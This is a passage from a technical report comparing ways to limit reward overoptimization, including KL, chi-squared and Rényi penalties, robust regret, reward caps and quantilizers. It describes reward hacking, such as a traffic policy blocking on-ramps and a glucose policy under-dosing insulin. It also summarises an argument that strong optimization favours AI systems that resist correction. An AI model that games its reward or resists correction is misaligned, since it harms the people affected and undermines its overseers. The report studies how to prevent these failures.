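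Many developers use a very small KL penalty, or none, when training models to reason. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used a penalty coefficient, β, of only 0.001, and that DAPO, a popular training algorithm, has no KL penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs, also sets β to zero. It argues that a penalty limits the exploration needed to find new strategies. The base model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, so a penalty for departing from it would discourage the behavior that training should teach.

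In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) similarly argue that staying near a reference policy in RLHF can be useful but also suppresses valuable improvement. Their method adjusts the reward to allow for errors and has no explicit KL penalty. Its highest gold score was 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard algorithms. This shows that a policy can do well without an explicit penalty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

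Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems using DAPO until its accuracy on separate competition problems was about to decline. They then continued training from that point with KL penalties of different strengths. The reference policy was the best version of the model so far. Accuracy on the separate problems fell immediately with no penalty, and penalties with β of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the collapse. With β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but the model stopped improving.

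Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. KL(π‖π₀) is large if the new policy often produces outputs that were rare under the reference, but it stays small if the policy abandons outputs that used to be common. Suppose the reference policy uses two solution methods equally often, and training makes the model use the first one 99.9% of the time. KL(π‖π₀) is then 0.69 nats, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693, even if the second method disappears. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π), is 2.8 nats and grows without limit as the second method's probability approaches zero.

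In the basic objective, the charge for dropping the second method is about 0.07 when β = 0.1. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, dropping it pays whenever this raises accuracy on the training problems by more than 7 percentage points. With β = 0.001, a gain of 0.07 points is enough. (Actual reasoning algorithms rescale the rewards, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.)

Adding a useful new behavior can increase divergence from the reference policy more than narrowing does. If the reference policy stops reasoning early in one answer out of 1,000, and the best policy would do so in half of its answers, the change adds 2.8 nats of divergence. That is four times as much as abandoning one of two equally common solution methods adds. A penalty large enough to prevent the narrowing could therefore also prevent the improvement, which is consistent with what happened at β = 1.

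The experiment's measurements support this explanation. After 100 further training steps, larger penalties had sharply reduced KL(π‖π₀) but had reduced KL(π₀‖π) much less. The result held for two ways of estimating the divergence. Using the original base model as the reference did not solve the problem, because accuracy then fell rapidly.

Huang and colleagues distinguish this failure from reward hacking because the reward checked for correct answers in both training and testing. The policy had learned patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. But Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a limited set of examples as the proxy and general performance as the target. On that view, the experiment shows that a KL penalty can fail to prevent overoptimization even when the reward scores every training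 answer correctly.

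## Whether another limit or a better proxy does more than a KL penalty

A KL penalty has two main weaknesses. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, it barely penalizes a policy for rare answers that the proxy wildly overrates. And unless the KL limit happens to be tight enough, it doesn't stop the policy before further optimization starts to lower the true reward. Researchers have proposed stricter measures of distance, corrections to the proxy, caps on the reward and limits on optimization. These remedies differ in which of the two weaknesses they address.

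### Charging more for rare outputs

The chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio where the KL divergence uses its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) [π(y) / π₀(y)] − 1.

Keeping only the top 1% of answers gives a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Keeping only the top 0.1% raises the chi-squared divergence to 999, but the KL divergence to only 6.9 nats.

The steeper charge limits how much error a policy can pick up. If the error X has standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

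E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] ≤ σ√χ².

The corresponding KL limit, σ√(2K), requires a tail no heavier than a normal distribution's. The chi-squared limit requires only that σ is finite, and it holds whether or not the error depends on the target.

The table applies both measures to two power laws. In each row, the policy makes extreme errors more common but still rare.

| Tail of the error | New probability of extreme errors | Rise in the average error | KL divergence in nats | Chi-squared divergence |
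|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1/1,000 above 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1/t³ | 1/1,000,000 above 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/t^1.5 | 1/1,000,000 above 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.000006 | 0.001 |

For the first power law, the chi-squared divergence is about t, so larger errors require more divergence and a fixed limit on it rules them out. Since σ is about 0.87, the average error can't rise by more than about 0.87 if the divergence is at most 1. For the second power law, the chi-squared divergence falls toward zero as t increases, just as the KL divergence does. The variance is infinite, so the bound σ√χ² doesn't limit the increase in average error.

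A real reward model scores finitely many texts, so its errors have a finite variance, but a developer may badly underestimate the variance. In the earlier example with errors of +100 or −100 in one case out of 100, σ is 10. A developer who checked 100 cases and found no error would estimate σ as zero.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee that the target improves. They define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation r with the target under the reference policy. The proxy and target may differ by any amount in situations the reference policy rarely reaches. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy scores lower on the target than the reference policy does.

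This definition doesn't refer to causation. A causally valid proxy will often satisfy it, but so will a symptom of the target.

Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in the average proxy and target relative to the reference policy, each in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔV ≥ (1/r) [ΔU − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

This is because the proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the target and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The chi-squared divergence limits how far training can raise the remainder, so any further rise in the proxy must come from the target. For example, if r = 0.8, training raises the proxy by two standard deviations, and the chi-squared divergence is 5, then the target must have risen by at least 0.82 standard deviations. If the divergence is above 11.1, the target may not have risen at all.

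The guarantee still holds when the cause has a turning point. In the quadratic example, suppose that h is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that training raises its mean without changing its spread. Under the reference policy, the straight-line proxy then has a correlation of 0.997 with the target.

| Average h after training | Actual gain in the target | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
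| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | None |
| 10 | 8.1 | None |

A developer who maximized the guaranteed gain would stop near h = 3, far short of the turning point at 10, and get about 3.1 of the 8.1 units available. They would stop at nearly the same place in the second world, where the target keeps rising linearly, and would miss out on much more.

To use the guarantee, a developer needs to estimate r by measuring the target on a sample of the reference policy's outputs. This is easier than measuring the target throughout training. But if the new policy does something that the reference policy never does, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the result guarantees nothing.

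### Comparing states as well as actions

A language model that answers one question in effect makes a single choice, so comparing the probabilities of its answers is enough. An agent that acts over many steps also changes the situations it will face later. If the reference policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of a mistake it can't undo, and training raises this to 1%, the average KL divergence is only about 0.014 nats per step, but the chance of making the mistake within 100 steps rises from 10% to 63%.

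Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each state and action pair, with later steps counting for less. They show that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee that the target improves.

In their blood glucose simulation, a policy learned to give slightly less insulin because the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin. Its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

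The other tasks also had hackable proxies. In traffic control, a few autonomous cars drove among human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and total commute time measured the target. Speed is plausibly a causal proxy, since driving faster shortens a trip. But without a penalty, the policy raised average speed by blocking highway on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely and left other cars waiting indefinitely. In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the language-model task, a small reward model supplied the proxy and a larger one supplied the target.

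The table gives the median target over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
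| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | — |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | — |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | — |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | — |
| Trained on the target | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | — |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose task, comparing states as well as actions raised the KL result from −73.4 to −48.9, while replacing KL with chi-squared added only 1.3. KL on states gave the best pandemic result, but it was still much worse than training on the target. For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the 0.27 standard deviation of the KL results across runs.

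The comparison makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the target to choose each penalty's strength, and a developer has to choose without it. Chi-squared penalties and penalties on states also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more than their best scores.

### Preparing for the worst target

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but consider every possible target that has it. They train the policy that does best under the least favorable of these targets. In the same notation as before, the worst case is

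ΔV = rΔU − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (ΔU)²).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of two standard deviations and a chi-squared divergence of 5, the target rises by at least 1.0 under the new formula and at least 0.82 under the earlier one. Both formulas reach zero at the same divergence, 11.1 in this example, so the new one doesn't show that any additional policies improve the target. It ranks policies differently, though, and penalizes divergence more heavily when the correlation is low.

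Part of the practical improvement comes from measuring the distance between the new policy and the reference policy more accurately. Both methods train a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' behavior, and use it to estimate the probability ratios. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so its policy still visited states that the reference policy never reached. Training the network longer improved the original method's worst-case results even with the old objective.

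The new method did even better in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual target. The worst-case figures exclude runs that entered regions the reference policy never visited, where the target's worst possible value has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues report separately how often that happened.

They also tuned r, choosing the value that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee doesn't apply.

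A second version assumes that the target is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. A designer can see from its worst-case weights which features the policy could neglect. The assumption helped when the features were right, but the advantage shrank when the true target included features missing from training. This version therefore gives less protection to a developer who overlooks an attribute, and an overlooked attribute causes the damage when attributes share limited resources.

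### Raising the order of the divergence

The chi-squared divergence belongs to a family that can penalize rare outputs still more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π‖π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ π(y) [π(y) / π₀(y)]^(α−1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For an error whose tail falls as 1/tᵃ, with a greater than 1, a fixed budget limits the average error if α is greater than a/(a − 1). The order must exceed 1.5 for the first power law in the table above and 3 for the second, so order 4 would work for the second, while chi-squared fails because it corresponds to order 2.

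Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a limit of this kind. Each answer's probability is proportional to

π₀(y) · (U(y) − t)₊^(1/(α−1)),

where t is a cutoff and the plus sign means that answers scoring below it get zero probability. At order 2, an answer that scores 1,000 above the cutoff gets 100 times the weight of one that scores 10 above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the factor would be e⁹⁹⁰.

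Raising the order of a Rényi penalty doesn't stop a policy from abandoning useful behavior. In the earlier example of two equally common solution methods, dropping one completely gives a divergence of log 2 at every order, the same as KL. A Rényi penalty would therefore be no better than KL at preventing the narrowing that Huang and colleagues found in mathematical training.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the rise in the average proxy if the proxy's tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some constants K and θ. When θ is below 1, these tails are heavy, but lighter than power laws or lognormals. The bound shows that the rise is finite but is too loose to give a useful estimate of its size. With θ = 0.5 and order 2, it allows a rise of about 335 times the scale of the scores even when the policy is identical to the reference and the actual rise is zero.

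The guarantee also covers only the proxy, not the target. Keeping the top fraction q of answers gives a Rényi divergence of log(1/q) at every order, so the guarantee applies. But if the target is light-tailed and the error is independent of it and heavy-tailed in this way, the target's average still returns to its starting value as q shrinks toward zero. The target can therefore lose all its gains even though keeping the proxy finite rules out catastrophic Goodhart as defined here.

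To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and measured the target with a stronger one. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of answers doesn't change.

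The target rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but it typically rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The pattern was similar in the attack on a newer reward model, described earlier. Penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced extreme scores, and the scores from a separate reward model leveled off instead of falling.

This evidence supports stricter penalties but doesn't isolate the benefit of a higher order. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 in all these comparisons. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so with the same β, a higher order penalizes a given policy at least as much, and usually more. The higher orders may have prevented a collapse partly by stopping the policy earlier, which a larger KL penalty could also do. A fairer test would compare the target at matched distances, or tune β separately for each order.

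Like KL, these divergences do not depend on how an output affects the target, so they do not penalize moving toward a turning point more heavily than steady improvement.

### Correcting the reward for possible errors

Wang, Liu and Blanchet use no explicit KL penalty and change the reward instead of the distance. They argue that restricting the policy doesn't settle what it should optimize. For each prompt, they consider every set of true scores whose total difference from the proxy scores is at most δ. They then choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same true scores.

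Suppose there are only two answers, with proxy scores of 3 and 2, and δ = 2. Minimizing worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. Maximizing the worst-case score, the more usual kind of robust optimization, gives each answer half the time and so ignores the ranking. The usual approach was also too cautious in the experiments, where its highest target was only 0.79, well below those of both the regret method and the standard algorithms.

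The regret method hedges against an overrated answer only if δ is large enough. In the quadratic example, suppose the policy chooses between h = 2, where the line gives 3.7, and h = 20, where it gives 36.1. The method always chooses h = 20 unless δ is above 32.4. The largest error in the designer's data is 0.07, so the data would give the designer no reason to choose such a large δ. Hedging against a rare error of +100 would also require a δ far larger than most errors.

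Making δ very large isn't safe either. As δ grows, the best policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, most of which are nonsense. A strong KL penalty instead keeps the policy close to a working language model. Wang and colleagues use KL divergence to help set δ during training, so their method still relies partly on a reference policy.

Averaging several reward models is another way to improve the proxy. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, such an ensemble raised the target only slightly above its level under the reference policy. If the models all learned from the same ordinary answers, they can miss the same turning point. New measurements on the current policy's answers address the problem more directly, if developers collect them before the harm occurs.

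### Capping the reward

A developer can also cap each score. In the example with errors of +100 and −100, suppose every score above 2 counts as 2 and best-of-n breaks ties at random. As n grows, best-of-n returns a random answer from those above the cap, whose average target is 1.94. With a cap of 3, the average is 0.69, because most answers that reach this cap have the +100 error.

Capping also makes the KL limit useful against heavy tails. If the error can't vary by more than w across all answers, a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average error by at most w√(K/2). When the proxy and target both lie between 0 and 1, w is 2, so 0.02 nats can add at most 0.2 to the average error. At 0.5 nats the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the proxy can't rise by more than 1 anyway.

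A cap that takes effect early enough can protect against a turning point. In the quadratic example, a cap of 9.1 gives the same reward for every h of 5 or more. If there is also a penalty for distance, the policy gains little by going much past 5, where the target is 7.5. A cap of 18.1 would let it reach the target's peak, while a cap of 36.1 would reward it for continuing to h = 20, where the target is zero. Even the 9.1 cap needs the distance penalty, because without it h = 5 and h = 20 would earn the same reward.

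The main drawback of a cap is that training rewards all outcomes above it equally, even when some are much better. A floor does the same for outcomes below it, even when some are much worse, as in the example of the trading agent. Caps make sense when "good enough" has a clear meaning, but are harder to justify when a few exceptional successes provide most of the value.

### Choosing among the best ordinary outputs

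Laidlaw and colleagues list quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, among the alternatives to their method. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This is the admissions office's method from the start of this report, with a random choice added at the end.

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs, as ranked by the proxy, makes no output more than 1/q times as probable as it was under that policy. If the reference policy causes some harm once in a million outputs, a top-1% quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. This bound holds for any harm, however the proxy scores it, so it covers both rare errors and turning points. The bound is weak if the reference policy already causes harm in 1% of its outputs, because a top-1% quantilizer could then cause it every time.

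In the quadratic example, with a standard deviation of 1 for h, choosing from the top 1% raises the average target from 1.8 to 6.0. The turning point hardly matters, because the reference policy almost never produces an h above 10. With a standard deviation of 6, it produces an h above 10 about 7% of the time. Choosing from the top 1% then raises the average target from −1.7 to 4.8, but choosing from the top 0.1% lowers it to −2.8.

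A small probability of harm doesn't ensure that selection is useful. In the example with errors of ±100, choosing from the top 0.5% brings the average target value back to almost zero. A quantilizer also can't produce anything that the reference policy never would, and its protection weakens if it acts repeatedly. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps could make a sequence of actions ten billion times as probable as it is under the reference policy.

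### Limiting optimization itself

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that other things besides distance from a reference policy are worth limiting. It studies an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. The proxy depends only on outcomes and contains limited information about what the designer wants. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result a policy can achieve without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The lower one is based on the result of competently optimizing a reward unrelated to those wishes.

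One of its examples is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep running the grid. Random changes are unlikely to do much damage, since the agent would need some skill even to get a change accepted. Serious damage requires competence directed at the wrong objective. The paper argues that making such an objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take a prohibitive amount of information, but that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

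This fits the quadratic example, but a developer can know that a good limit exists without knowing where to set it. The argument also concerns a fixed objective, so it doesn't rule out revising the proxy as the system improves or rewarding actions directly.

Maier and colleagues base their call for a general limit partly on flaws in training. They argue that training never satisfies its objective perfectly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and algorithms stop short of the best solution, and that the objective misses part of what developers intend. Under strong optimization, they expect these gaps to favor systems that preserve themselves and resist correction, since both behaviors help with many goals. Because a loss of control could be irreversible, they think developers can't rely on finding the breaking point by experiment.

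The irreversibility is a good reason for caution. But if no one can tell in advance where the proxy will fail, developers can't set a limit just below that point. A conservative limit would give up real benefits wherever the proxy would have kept working. Maier and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers dispute whether strong optimization inevitably produces systems that seek to preserve themselves.

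In their first step, they count stopping training early as one way a system fails to satisfy its objective. But when the proxy is wrong, stopping early can protect the target, so imperfect optimization is not always an additional danger.

A general limit on optimization would also need a unit that works across methods. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n overoptimize at very different KL divergences, so a single KL cap could be too loose for one and needlessly strict for the other. A cap on computation would have a similar problem, because the same amount of computation can go into searching for high scores or into checking whether they are correct.
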